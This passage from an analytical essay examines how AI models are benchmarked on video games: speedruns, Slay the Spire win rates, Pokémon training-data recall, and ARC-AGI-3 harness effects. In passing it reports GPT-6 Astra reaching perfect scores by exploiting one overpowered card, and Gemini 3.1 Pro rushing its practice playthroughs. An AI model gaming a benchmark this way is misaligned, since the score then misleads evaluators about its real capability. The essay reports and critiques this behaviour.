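The offline tests come closer to that kind of practice, and they show how much the budget matters. Normally, a model submits one list per round for 200 rounds. In one experiment, the researchers kept the models, the slow starting route and the number of rounds the same, but let the model test up to 200 of its own lists in each round before choosing which to submit.

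| Model | Game | Frames, one test per round | Frames, up to 200 tests per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SuperTux | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| Kimi K3 | SuperTux | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| GLM 5.2 | SuperTux | 8,887 | 2,228 |
| GLM 5.2 | Super Mario Land | 5,643 | 2,314 |

With more tests, the models finished SuperTux four to five times faster, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 7% of the human record. On Super Mario Land, GLM 5.2 came within 3%, after testing 220,000 lists over about 114 hours. It got that close in large part because it made so many attempts, so the time alone doesn't show that it is a brilliant player. Still, random button presses would be very unlikely to produce that time, so the model must have made some use of the results it received.

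The paired role-playing games also gave different results. Ten models each started from a working route to the first gym. On Pokémon, every model submitted at least one faster route, but none improved the time by more than 1%. On Tuxemon, GLM 5.3 and Grok 4.6 improved their times by 6.9% and 5.9%, while four models never submitted a route that still reached the gym. The models' rankings on the two games were almost unrelated (correlation −0.18).

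*SpeedrunBench* takes this to mean that results on a popular game don't predict results on an unfamiliar one. That may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The Pokémon scores are all within about 1% of each other, so small chance differences could decide their ranking, and the two rankings might not agree even if both games required exactly the same skills.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a recording of an already very fast full game of Super Mario Brothers, which takes 18,834 frames. After 200 rounds, the model had saved three frames, about a twentieth of a second. The recording dates from 2003 and its makers' community lists it as obsolete, so the model improved on an old route rather than the best known one.

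### Difficulty settings and win rates

Pokémon protects a player's progress better than most games do. In Slay the Spire, the player climbs a tower, fighting enemies with a deck of cards and adding new cards along the way. A player who dies loses the deck and starts again at the bottom, with different cards and enemies. Winning requires getting through the whole tower in one attempt, so a player can't keep advancing despite defeats.

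*AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports results from SpireClimb, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI published in October 2026. The best models won over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at the easiest setting, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

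"The model beats Slay the Spire" could describe either result, so the claim needs both a difficulty level and a win rate. Even at the hardest setting, a model with a 20% win rate has an 89% chance of winning at least once in ten attempts, and after one win its developer could truthfully say that it beat the game.

Models that win only 20% of games at the hardest setting may still be likely to survive each fight. Suppose a game consists of 20 equally dangerous fights. Winning 90% of games requires a 99.5% chance of surviving each fight, while winning 20% requires 92%. This small difference in each fight produces a large gap in win rates because the player can't retry.

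Evidence from a different kind of AI suggests that a low win rate doesn't mean luck makes most games impossible to win. GIGAZINE's *自宅のPCでAIに「Slay the Spire」を1380万回プレイさせたところ最高難度で勝率90％に到達* describes Amber Eye, a program that an individual developer trained on a home computer. After about a month and 13.8 million games, the developer reported a 90% win rate at the highest difficulty, including wins against a hidden boss. If that is accurate, a strong player can win most games at that difficulty, and the language models could play much better than they do.

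Amber Eye also shows how partial scores can be useful. When the developer rewarded only wins, the program lost so often that it came to rate every choice as a losing one and stopped learning. The developer then also rewarded it for getting further and for staying healthy. It won its first game after about 460,000 attempts. The added rewards distinguished better losing games from worse ones, and researchers can use partial scores in the same way to compare weak models. But partial scores can't replace the win rate. Park and colleagues score Slay the Spire by the number of floors reached, so a model that always died at the final boss would get a high score without ever winning.

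Results on the sequel, Slay the Spire 2, are equally varied. According to The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2*, the game's developers say that people win 16% of games at the lowest difficulty, while leading models won none in five setups. A research group then built AgenticSTS, a harness that writes a new, short prompt for each decision instead of sending the model an ever longer history. With this harness, the model won three out of ten games without stored lessons and six out of ten with a library of tactical advice. If the advice made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still occur by chance about 18% of the time, so showing that it helped would take more games.

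Difficulty levels can separate systems that look similar at the lowest setting. A headline could say that AI beats Slay the Spire 2 about either AgenticSTS or AlphaDefect, but the two systems reached different levels. The Decoder reports that AgenticSTS reached levels 6 to 8 when it could keep learning between games, but only levels 2 to 4 when it couldn't. Higher levels add handicaps such as stronger attacks and less gold, and at level 10 the player has to beat two final bosses in a row. AUTOMATON's *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生* reports that AlphaDefect, which was trained specifically for the game by reinforcement learning, wins 80% of its games at that level.

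A perfect score can be misleading too if it depends on a flaw in the game. Epoch AI's page *Benjamin Ou* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts at a benchmark based on the board game Earthborne Rangers by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI has now banned the card. Finding the exploit took some skill, and speedrunners win praise for such discoveries. But a model that wins with one card hasn't shown that it can handle the rest of the game, so its results after the ban will be better evidence of whether it can.

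## Had the model already learned the game from its training data?

Language models learn from text collected from the web, where people have written about Pokémon since the 1990s. Walkthroughs list every item, fan sites reproduce the maps, and other pages transcribe the dialogue. A model may therefore know a great deal about Pokémon Red before it receives its first screenshot. Researchers call it contamination when a test's content is in a model's training data.

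Contamination can give a model the answer to a maths question, but it usually gives the model only part of what it needs to play a game. A model that knows where the first gym is still has to walk there. A run can therefore combine recall and play, with the model remembering the route and using the screen to follow it.

### Plot, locations and puzzles

A guide to Pokémon covers what happens in the story and in what order, where to find places and items, and how to solve individual puzzles. These three kinds of knowledge differ in how much they help a player, and models don't seem to have learned them equally well.

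Claude could recall parts of the plot from the beginning. Engadget reported in April 2025 that it could name the gym leaders in the order the player meets them. According to viewers of the stream, later Claude models could also recall locations, including roughly where the cave exits are and which floor of Silph Co. has a key (the fifth).

The most valuable fact that viewers noticed was that the player has to cut down a tree on the east side of Cerulean City to continue past it. Gemini remembered this in 2025, and some viewers said this was why it got so much further than Claude. Another explanation was that Claude couldn't tell this tree from the others. Both may be right, since a player who knows to look for a tree on the east side can find it with much worse eyesight.

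Models seem to learn very little from their training data about how to solve individual puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 was presumably trained on guides to Victory Road, but it didn't recognize the switches there and stayed in the cave for months. A written solution to a boulder puzzle is also hard to use, because the player first has to match the description to the boulders on the screen.

Some of what a model recalls is wrong for the game it is playing. In later Pokémon games, Pokémon Centers have red roofs and shops have blue ones. In the coloured version of Pokémon Red on the stream, Cerulean City's Pokémon Center has a blue roof, and viewers say every Claude model at first mistook it for a shop.

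### What Fable 5 wrote down in advance

The best-documented case of recall comes from an attempt to replicate Claude Fable 5's FireRed run. Qingze Hu, the programmer who wrote *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, built a harness of about 800 lines that gave the model screenshots and its own notes but no map, coordinates or guide. The roughly 350-word instructions gave general advice, such as trying something different after several failures and treating old notes as guesses.

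Hu ran the model once, on 13 July 2026, in a session of 6 hours and 45 minutes.

| Milestone | Turn | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| First creature chosen, first fight against the rival won | 72 | $1.58 |
| Parcel delivered to Professor Oak | 278 | $7.24 |
| Trainers in Viridian Forest beaten | 679 | $21.85 |
| Pikachu caught in Viridian Forest | 1,157 | $40.71 |
| Pewter City reached | 1,381 | $50.14 |
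| First badge | 1,785 | $65.40 |
| Turn limit reached, on Route 3 | 2,000 | $73.50 |

Hu was ready to publish this as a successful replication when he read the model's reasoning. At turn 78, the model had written in its notes that it would beat its rival, go north to Viridian City, collect an item called Oak's Parcel from the shop and bring it back to Professor Oak. The game had not yet mentioned the parcel, which a shop clerk handed over at turn 219.

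Other entries fit the same pattern. The model correctly predicted that its rival would choose Charmander. On Route 3, it identified an ordinary trainer as the boy with a well-known line about shorts, and tried to recall which creatures he uses. The game was in Chinese, but the model's notes and reasoning used "Viridian" 304 times and "Brock" 153 times. The English names alone would be weak evidence, since a model could translate the names without having learned the route. The parcel is conclusive evidence of recall because the model named it before its name had appeared on the screen.

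The model did this despite an instruction in capital letters to trust only the screen and its notes, and not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon games. Hu argues that no instruction could have worked, because a model needs earlier knowledge even to recognize a health bar and can't switch off only the part that came from walkthroughs. He notes that the model treated its memories as guesses until the screen confirmed them. The instruction didn't stop recall. It may have reduced the model's reliance on memory, but Hu didn't publish a run without it for comparison.

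It is harder to say how much the recall helped. The parcel errand is easy enough that a player who had never heard of it would soon find the shop. The table also suggests that the model's memory had gaps. After beating the trainers in Viridian Forest, the model needed about 700 more turns to reach Pewter City, the next town. It spent some of these catching a Pikachu and probably some on training, but a player who knew the forest's layout should have got out sooner. Hu compares the model's memory to a script, but the model seems to have remembered the story better than the paths.

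His estimate that the model could finish the game in tens of thousands of turns, for a few thousand dollars, assumes a constant pace. But the caves and buildings later in the game contain more puzzles, which are the part of a guide that models appear to remember least.

### The same harness on other games

To find out how much the model relied on what it remembered from training, Hu ran the same model and harness on Pokémon Crystal, also in Chinese, which is set in a different region, Johto. The model never got past Route 29, near the start of the game, even though it worked out that the player can jump down ledges but not climb them, tried one gap after another and recorded each failure. Hu attributes this to the model knowing Johto's story only in outline, whereas it knew FireRed's in detail.

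The result is real, but factors other than memory of the training data could explain it. Hu published only one Crystal session, which lasted 763 turns and ended when he ran out of credit. During that session, the model failed to cross the route three times, and restarts sent it back to the beginning. If the three attempts were equally long, each lasted about 254 turns, fewer than the 278 the model had needed to deliver the parcel in FireRed. The attempts weren't independent, because the model kept its notes after each restart and could repeat an old mistake. The route may also be harder to cross than its counterpart in FireRed.

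Crystal is also a poor choice for a game that the model doesn't know. It is popular and has many guides, and Gemini 3 Pro has finished it, though in a harness that gave it more help. Hu had no separate measure of how well Fable 5 remembered Johto. He inferred a weak memory partly from the weak play, then used it to explain that play. His case would be stronger if he had first asked the model questions about both regions and predicted from its answers where it would do well. The session does show that a model that gets through the opening of one Pokémon game can get stuck in the opening of another.

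A later run makes the Crystal result harder to interpret. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, Hu reports that in August 2026 the model won the first badge of Pokémon Sapphire after about 1,110 turns, almost 700 fewer than in FireRed. Sapphire is set in a third region, Hoenn, and the model knew the game's story well. Before entering a forest, it predicted that it would meet a criminal gang and a researcher there. Throughout the run, it also wrote in its notes that it was playing Ruby, the companion game, and it never checked.

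The Sapphire run fits Hu's view that good memory and good play go together, but he had changed the harness by then. He no longer told the model what to write in its notes or advised it to use short button sequences, and he attributes the faster progress mainly to these changes. They might have helped on Route 29 too. Running Crystal again in the newer harness would be an easy way to find out.

Hu also tested a different model on the same game, FireRed. *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* describes how Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got only halfway through Viridian Forest in about 2,000 turns and won no badge. Kimi K3 also predicted the parcel before receiving it. But it didn't know whether Professor Oak's lab was to the north or the south, and it had to find its way around the ledges on Route 1 by trial and error.

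This comparison suggests that recalling the plot isn't enough to play well, since both models could recall the part about the parcel. Hu concludes that remembering the map has a major effect on progress. That is plausible, but the two models differ in much more than what they remember. Kimi K3 lost a few hundred turns because it overwrote its notes and no longer had a record of delivering the parcel. It set out to collect the parcel again, until it worked out that its team was too advanced for that stage of the game. Recalling the story may have made this mistake worse, because it gave the model a convincing next step that it had already completed.

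### Knowing a game and playing it

Karten and colleagues, who organized the PokéAgent Challenge, don't think contamination makes Pokémon a bad test. They accept that models have read a lot about types of creatures, damage formulas and strategy. But they argue that contamination mostly inflates scores on tests where a model can recognize or retrieve an answer, and that using the same knowledge to make thousands of good decisions, with only part of the game visible, is a fundamentally different task.

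Their own results support part of this. Pokémon Emerald is thoroughly documented, yet leading models completed about 0% of its opening without a specialized harness. If reading guides were enough to play the game, these models would have done much better. Claude's months stuck in Victory Road on the stream are also hard to explain if the model had a usable walkthrough.

However, this shows only that knowledge isn't enough by itself, and contamination can inflate a result as long as the knowledge helps. Knowledge clearly helps people. In the Atari experiment by Tsividis and colleagues, players who had read Frostbite's manual scored about five times as much in their first game as those who hadn't.

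A simple calculation shows why knowledge might help a strong player more than a weak one. Suppose that an item is in one of *n* buildings and the player searches them in a random order. On average, the player has to search this many buildings:

(*n* + 1) / 2

A player looking for the right building among ten searches 5.5 on average. A player who remembers the right one searches only that building, which saves 4.5 searches. But memory doesn't help a player who can't get through a door. The early models on Emerald had this kind of problem, so we can't infer from their failure how much a more capable model gains from the same guides.

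Fable 5 offers a partial test, because Sapphire and Emerald share a region and a first gym leader, Roxanne. It beat her with only screenshots, notes and summaries, and before the fight it had already written down the errands that come afterward. The harness supplied a form of memory, so the comparison with earlier models isn't exact, but it suggests that models have become much better at acting on what they have read. If so, contamination is a bigger problem for recent results than for those of 2025.

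Karten and colleagues also point out that competitive Pokémon keeps changing as players invent strategies and organizers adjust the rules, so memorized advice goes out of date. This is a good argument for using battles as a test, but it doesn't apply to the story mode of Pokémon Red, which has stayed the same since 1996.

### Did Anthropic train Claude on Pokémon?

A model can learn from game guides without its developer intending it, because they are all over the web. A developer could also deliberately train the model on the game, either by adding more text about Pokémon to the training data or by letting the model practise and rewarding progress. No public evidence shows that Anthropic did either with Fable 5.

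The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic has used Pokémon to showcase its models since February 2025, and companies often train for tests they know the public will watch. Performance also jumped with Fable 5. Opus 4.6 was stuck in Red for months and Opus 4.7 finished it with several aids, while Fable 5 finished FireRed in about 50 hours from screenshots alone. According to a comment in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, that was about an hour faster than GPT-5.5, which had a much heavier harness.

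Karten (2026) seems to take such training for granted. In a social media post, *Training VLMs to use vision-only inputs to play games*, he wrote that his group had already trained a small model to play from images alone, and that it was great to see "a scaled up version". This shows that the method exists and that an expert found it natural to describe Fable 5 as a scaled-up version of it, but the post contains no evidence about what Anthropic did.

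Hu was struck by how precise the model's memory was. When he asked a much smaller Qwen model about FireRed's three starting creatures, it named creatures from two other regions. But larger models generally remember more, so one would expect this difference even without special training. Fable 5's detailed knowledge of Hoenn also makes it less likely that someone trained it on guides to FireRed in particular.

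There are other arguments that the model was not deliberately trained on the game. Engadget reported in 2025 that a much earlier Claude model had not been trained to play Pokémon Red. When Opus 4.7 finished the game, some viewers asked whether it had received special training. Others answered that Anthropic would surely have done this earlier, and that each Claude had improved on the last in small steps. This argument is fair for Opus 4.7 but less convincing for Fable 5, which improved by much more.

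Hu has proposed quizzing several companies' models on obscure FireRed facts. If only Claude did well, that would suggest it had special training on the game. If all the large models did well, they probably learned the facts from the web. The quiz would be useful and easy to run, but it would detect only extra training on text about the game. A model that had practised playing could have learned to read the game's graphics and move around its maps without learning any more trivia.

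Outsiders can't rely on technical detection either. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that existing methods often fail on models trained to reason before answering. If a developer trains a model on a test's content and then applies reinforcement learning, the later training hides the evidence. So a negative result wouldn't rule out that Fable 5 was trained on the game. The simplest solution would be for Anthropic to say whether Pokémon games were among the model's training tasks.

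### Screening for memorized content

Researchers can test what a model remembers about a game without letting it play. The lmgame-Bench study did this for two of its six games. It did not check the other four (Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush and Sokoban) this way, on the grounds that they have so many possible positions that a model is unlikely to have seen the ones in the test.

For Super Mario Bros., the researchers took ten frames from the start of the first level, shuffled them and asked six models to put them in order. The best model, o3, placed about 31% correctly, compared with 9% for random guessing. The researchers also asked models to describe the level. These descriptions matched the level less closely than an accurate description of the next level did, so the models didn't seem to know the layout well.

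Models that ordered the frames better also tended to play better. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.71 but was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), so the researchers concluded that memorized images weren't a major factor. With only six models, though, a test can easily miss a real relationship. Ordering frames is also an imperfect measure of memory, since a model can partly work out the order from how the pictures change.

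The screening found more evidence of memorization in Ace Attorney, a courtroom game whose full script is online. The researchers asked 11 models to write out the evidence and witness examinations from the first two cases, then used a program to measure how similar each text was to the real script. Models that came closer to the script tended to score higher in the game (correlation 0.77, p = 0.005).

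The researchers then tried to make memory less useful. They replaced the names of people and items with labels such as "Evidence A", reworded the background and the key contradictions, told the models to forget the game and made them explain each action. Afterwards, the correlation was no longer significant (p = 0.19), and they report that it had disappeared, although its value was 0.62.

That conclusion is too strong. The second figure, 0.62, comes from only six models, for which the correlation was 0.87 before the changes. The fall is an improvement, but 0.62 is still a fairly strong correlation. With all 11 models, the same correlation would have had a p-value of about 0.04, which is significant by the usual standard. The changes may have reduced the advantage from memory, but the data don't show that they removed it.

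The original correlation doesn't prove that memory caused the high scores either, since a more capable model may both remember more text and reason better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 reproduced the script about equally well, but Claude scored 6 points in the game and o1 scored 26, so how much of the script they could reproduce doesn't explain the difference between their scores.

### Changing the game

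A more direct check is to change the game and see whether the model still plays well. Researchers do the same with ordinary tests, and *EsoLang-Bench* describes two examples. After models had done well on GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, researchers wrote a similar new set, and some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on it. In the other example, changing only the order of the answers in a multiple-choice test reduced accuracy by up to 13%.

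According to Bulbapedia's *ROM hack*, early modifications of Pokémon games in the late 1990s mostly changed pictures and dialogue, and Pokémon Brown, from the early 2000s, was the first with a completely new region and plot. Changing the pictures tests whether a model depends on familiar graphics, but only a new map stops it from using a memorized route.

Hu's *The Brave Wanderer* reports a test of Fable 5 on Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game released in January 2026 in which the player joins the villains. Hu assumed that the model's training data contained almost no guides to the game. After 2,000 turns, the model was still in the middle of the first mission.

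| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Time a person would need to get as far | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Text the model generated | 513,000 tokens | 921,000 tokens |
| Times it wrote that something was "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |

The model covered 2.5 to 4.5 times as much of the game in FireRed as in Team Rocket Edition, going by Hu's estimates of human playing time. Hu also reports that it completed ten times as large a share of the main story in FireRed, but that is partly because Team Rocket Edition is long.

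The run also revealed a memory weakness that might not show up in FireRed, where a model that already knows roughly where things are has less need to remember what it has seen. At turn 456, the model walked past a building that it described as similar to a Pokémon Center. More than 1,100 turns later, it accepted a task that required going to the Pokémon Center, but went back to its base instead. It was still guessing where the building was when the run ended.

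Hu writes that the model owed half of its fluency in official games to guides, but his figures can't establish that share. He made only one run of each game, estimated the human times himself, and admits that the fan-made game opens in a much harder maze than Pallet Town. The harder maze makes the comparison overstate the value of memory. However, the fan-made game also reuses a warehouse from FireRed, and the model remembered that the original had doors with passwords. If this helped, it would bias the comparison in the other direction.

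Hu's proposed next test would deal with much of this. It would keep FireRed's graphics and rules but rearrange its map. People who have never played FireRed could play both versions, to show whether the new map is harder in itself. The effect of memory would then be roughly:

(model's turns on the new map / model's turns on the original) / (people's turns on the new map / people's turns on the original)

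Suppose, for example, that the model needs three times as many turns on the new map as on the old one, and people need 1.5 times as many. Dividing 3 by 1.5 gives 2, so the model's turn count rises by twice the factor that the harder map can explain.

Even this number would need careful interpretation. A model that expects Viridian City to be in the north will walk the wrong way in a version that puts it in the south, and may then do worse than it would with no memory of the game. A rearranged FireRed is therefore a good test of how much a model relies on memory, but it may underestimate how well the model can find its way around an unknown place. A little-known game, such as Tuxemon in SpeedrunBench's pairs, creates fewer false expectations but differs from Pokémon in other ways.

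Randomizing a game's map would prevent a model from memorizing the route. TASVideos' *Pokémon Emerald Rogue* describes a modified version of Emerald with randomized layouts. The player also starts a new run after failing, so results couldn't be compared directly with those from ordinary Emerald. But researchers could test the same model on many maps, which would also reduce the role of luck.

The last option is to test the model on a game released after its training ended. No one has to reprogram the game, and the model won't have seen a walkthrough as long as its developer is honest about the date and it can't search the web while it plays. But a sequel may share much of its world with older games, and a game is new for only a short time. Hu has published the full logs of his runs, so a future model may learn from Fable 5's mistakes in Team Rocket Edition. As of September 2026, Hu had not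 listed a result for the rearranged FireRed on his site.

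## Does success at one game carry over to other games and to work?

A version of FireRed with a rearranged map would show whether a model can play without remembering the route. A model that passed might still fail at a different game or at a job. Researchers use the term "generalisation" for a system doing well at games or tasks other than the ones where it learned or showed its ability.

A skill can carry over to new levels of the same game, to other games, or to tasks outside games, such as writing software. Each kind of transfer needs its own evidence. A program that has learned to solve one set of box-pushing puzzles may solve new ones without being any better at Tetris or online shopping.

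### New levels of the same game

Reinforcement learning researchers often tested agents on the same levels the agents had trained on. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI measured how misleading this can be. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs from the far left of a level to a coin at the far right and dies if it hits an obstacle. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train an agent on some and test it on others that it had never seen. They were interested in the difference:

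generalisation gap = success rate on training levels − success rate on new levels

In the game CoinRun, agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and a gap remained even with 16,000 training levels. The goal, controls and types of obstacle were the same in every level, so the agents had partly learned how to get through particular levels rather than how to play the game.

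Cobbe's group then made Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that in almost all of them, agents trained on a small set of levels again did worse on new levels. In some games, the gap closed only when agents trained on as many as 10,000 levels.

These agents started without any knowledge of the world, so the numbers don't apply to language models, but the method does. Pokémon Red has the same map in every run and every guide, so finishing it is weak evidence of how a model would do on new levels. Claude Fable 5's attempt at the fan-made Team Rocket Edition was closer to a test of that, and the model made much slower progress there than in FireRed. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) systematically tests whether what an agent has learned helps it in a new version of a game, using 20 games, some fixed and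 some reshuffled.

### Training on one game, testing on others

Hu and colleagues, who built lmgame-Bench, tested whether training a model on one game improves its performance on new levels, other games and tasks outside games. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on a simplified version of either Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, on a 6 × 6 board, or Tetris, on a 4 × 4 board. They then compared the trained models with the original.

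| Test | Original model | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 × 6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, 8 × 8 board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two types of piece | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks), text version | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, 1D version | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, 2D version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
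| GSM8K (school maths), one attempt | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (coding) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop (simulated online shopping) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

Training on Sokoban more than doubled the score on boards of the same size but raised it by only about half on larger boards. It also helped with the easier version of Tetris, while training on Tetris did little for Sokoban. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025) found a similar asymmetry between simple text games, where learning one game helped with a second more than the reverse. Evidence that one game helps with another therefore doesn't show that the benefit runs both ways.

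The results outside games are mixed. Maths scores hardly changed. The coding score fell by 30% after training on Sokoban, although Hu and colleagues describe coding as another area without transfer. Unless the drop is noise, practising the game made the model worse at coding, which is a more useful skill.

The WebShop score nearly tripled after training on Sokoban and nearly doubled after training on Tetris. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that skills from grid games can help with real-world decisions. But the tests used the same prompt format as the training, so part of the gain may have come from the model getting used to tasks that take many turns. On Blocksworld, training on Sokoban helped a lot with the 1D and 2D versions but not with the text version, so the model may have become better at reading layouts rather than at planning.

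### Small games without instructions

To test a language model on unfamiliar games, researchers need games that aren't in its training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, set up a studio to make them. Its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, has 135 games: 25 that anyone can play, 55 hidden ones for testing companies' models, and 55 more for a competition.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how its games work. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and gets no instructions. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. It has to work out what these actions do, what the objects are and what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognizable pictures such as keys, so a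 player can rely only on basic expectations about objects, shapes, physics and things that act with a purpose. They also checked that no two games were too alike by testing whether a single program that solved both could be much shorter than two separate programs.

The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number a person needs:

level score = (person's actions / model's actions)²

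If a person completes a level in 10 actions and the model takes 100, the model scores 1% for that level. It gets nothing for a level it doesn't complete and a small bonus for beating the person. Later levels count for more. Only actions in the game count, so reasoning longer between moves doesn't lower the model's score.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed every level, so a typical person wouldn't solve all the games. The formula also ignores people who failed a level and uses roughly the middle person among those who completed it. An average member of the public would therefore score below 100%.

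When the benchmark came out in March 2026, leading models scored close to zero. The first version of the foundation's paper reported a top score of 0.37%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and an April revision reported 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. If every game had five levels, as in the paper's worked example, a model that completed only the introductory level in four of the 55 games, as efficiently as a person, would score 0.48%.

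Scores then rose quickly. The foundation's July 2026 page *Claude Opus 5* reports a score of 30.16% for that model, and its September page *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra. Astra would get that score if it completed every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, since (1/1.26)² is about 0.63. It could also get a similar score by matching that baseline on most levels and failing the hardest. For example, a model that matches the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game but never completes the fifth scores 66.7%.

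In either case, this is strong evidence that language models can now learn unfamiliar games. The main doubt is whether their developers trained them on similar ones. The foundation believes that models were trained, intentionally or not, on puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks, both sets of coloured-grid puzzles. In a test of Gemini 3, the prompt didn't explain which number stood for which colour, yet the model's reasoning correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. A company could also generate thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3 for its model to practise on. The hidden games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones, which limits how much such practice would help, but we can't tell from the scores whether any took place.

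Researchers also disagree about how much of the early failure came from trouble reading the grids. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception wasn't the limit, because Opus 4.6 could solve at least one of the games in the right harness. *DiG-bench* (2026) raises some doubt about this. It imitated the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games in text, and on these versions people no longer needed fewer steps than models. But the text versions may be harder for people rather than easier for models, since people can take in a grid at a glance. With only five rough copies, the test mainly shows that the size of the human lead depends on how the game is presented.

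### Why Astra has two scores

The foundation published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, after running the same model in two harnesses.

A harness can greatly affect the score even though only game actions count towards it. Each picture has 4,096 squares, so a long history soon fills the context window, and a model that loses the record of what a key does has to use more actions to find out again. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the benchmark doesn't specify how a harness should handle context, memory, tools or planning. The foundation's Standard harness doesn't depend on which company made the model, while its Provider Adapter harness let Astra use context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

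Astra's 99.9% reflects OpenAI's features as well as its model, so the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with Opus 5's 30.16%.

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Astra's score depended on the model as well as the harness it used, because the harness still needed a model that could work out the rules of the games. A September 2026 headline in The Next Web overstated the case by attributing the score to the harness and not the model. The harness also seems to be more general than those that had worried the foundation in March, which researchers had designed around three public games and then tried on the other public games. With one from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Astra's 99.9% is an average over many games, and a single zero among 55 would have lowered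 it by almost two percentage points.

So 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other models, while 99.9% is the better estimate of what users could get from it with OpenAI's software. In March, the foundation expected that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the companies' own products. In September, it said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI (artificial general intelligence). It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

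Outside researchers can't easily check either score, because the foundation doesn't release the hidden games for general academic use. *Schema* (2026), for example, tests its method on the 25 public games. These are easier, and the foundation doesn't accept results on them as a measure of progress toward AGI.

### Practice at one long game

Most people who solved an ARC-AGI-3 game needed only minutes, but many skills take weeks of practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) describes a benchmark for skills that take longer to learn, in which models play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game because it is fairly obscure, so the models are unlikely to have learned much about it in training. It is also played almost entirely through text, so poor vision can't explain most failures. A person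 takes two to four hours to play through the part used in the benchmark, and mastering the game can take dozens of hours.

The models received the rulebook, a card database and a map, and played the same part 10 or 30 times. Epoch AI told them to aim for the highest score in the last 20% of playthroughs and encouraged them to take notes and learn from mistakes. An experienced player reached 20 of the 21 possible objectives.

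Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored far below that and did not improve across 30 playthroughs. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

Their tactics explain part of the failure. In this game, an attack removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round this way and gets around 15 rounds per day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and got 7.7 rounds per day, not many more than the 5.3 from random play. They often pursued an objective without first dealing with the creatures attacking them.

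The models also experimented very little. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Even a coarse count gives 32 types of deck, but each model used a single type in at least half of its practice playthroughs. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended playthroughs 21 to 24, its last chances to practise, as quickly as it could to reach the ones that counted.

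Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide, which raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. This suggested that poor note-taking wasn't the only problem, since with the guide the models no longer had to take those notes themselves. But a later Epoch AI guide with more specific instructions helped more.

The comparison with humans is weak because the expert's score comes from one person's recollection of one playthrough, and Epoch AI's estimate that beginners would complete between 0 and 8 objectives is a guess. The benchmark can show that these models didn't learn, but without data on how quickly people improve, it can't show how far the models fell behind an ordinary player.

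The scores are already out of date, since GPT-6 Astra often got a perfect score with the card that Epoch AI has now banned. Those perfect scores don't show whether it learned from practice. If it found the card during early playthroughs and used it in later ones, it learned something, but if it scored high from the start, it may just have been a better player already.

Weaknesses can also carry over from one game to another. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on 25 text adventures, which have no graphics to misread. In one, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions in their own history. The models on the Pokémon streams had similar trouble finding their way, so better image recognition alone may not fix the problem. These results are from August 2025, and newer models may do better.

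### Do good Pokémon battlers do well on other tests?

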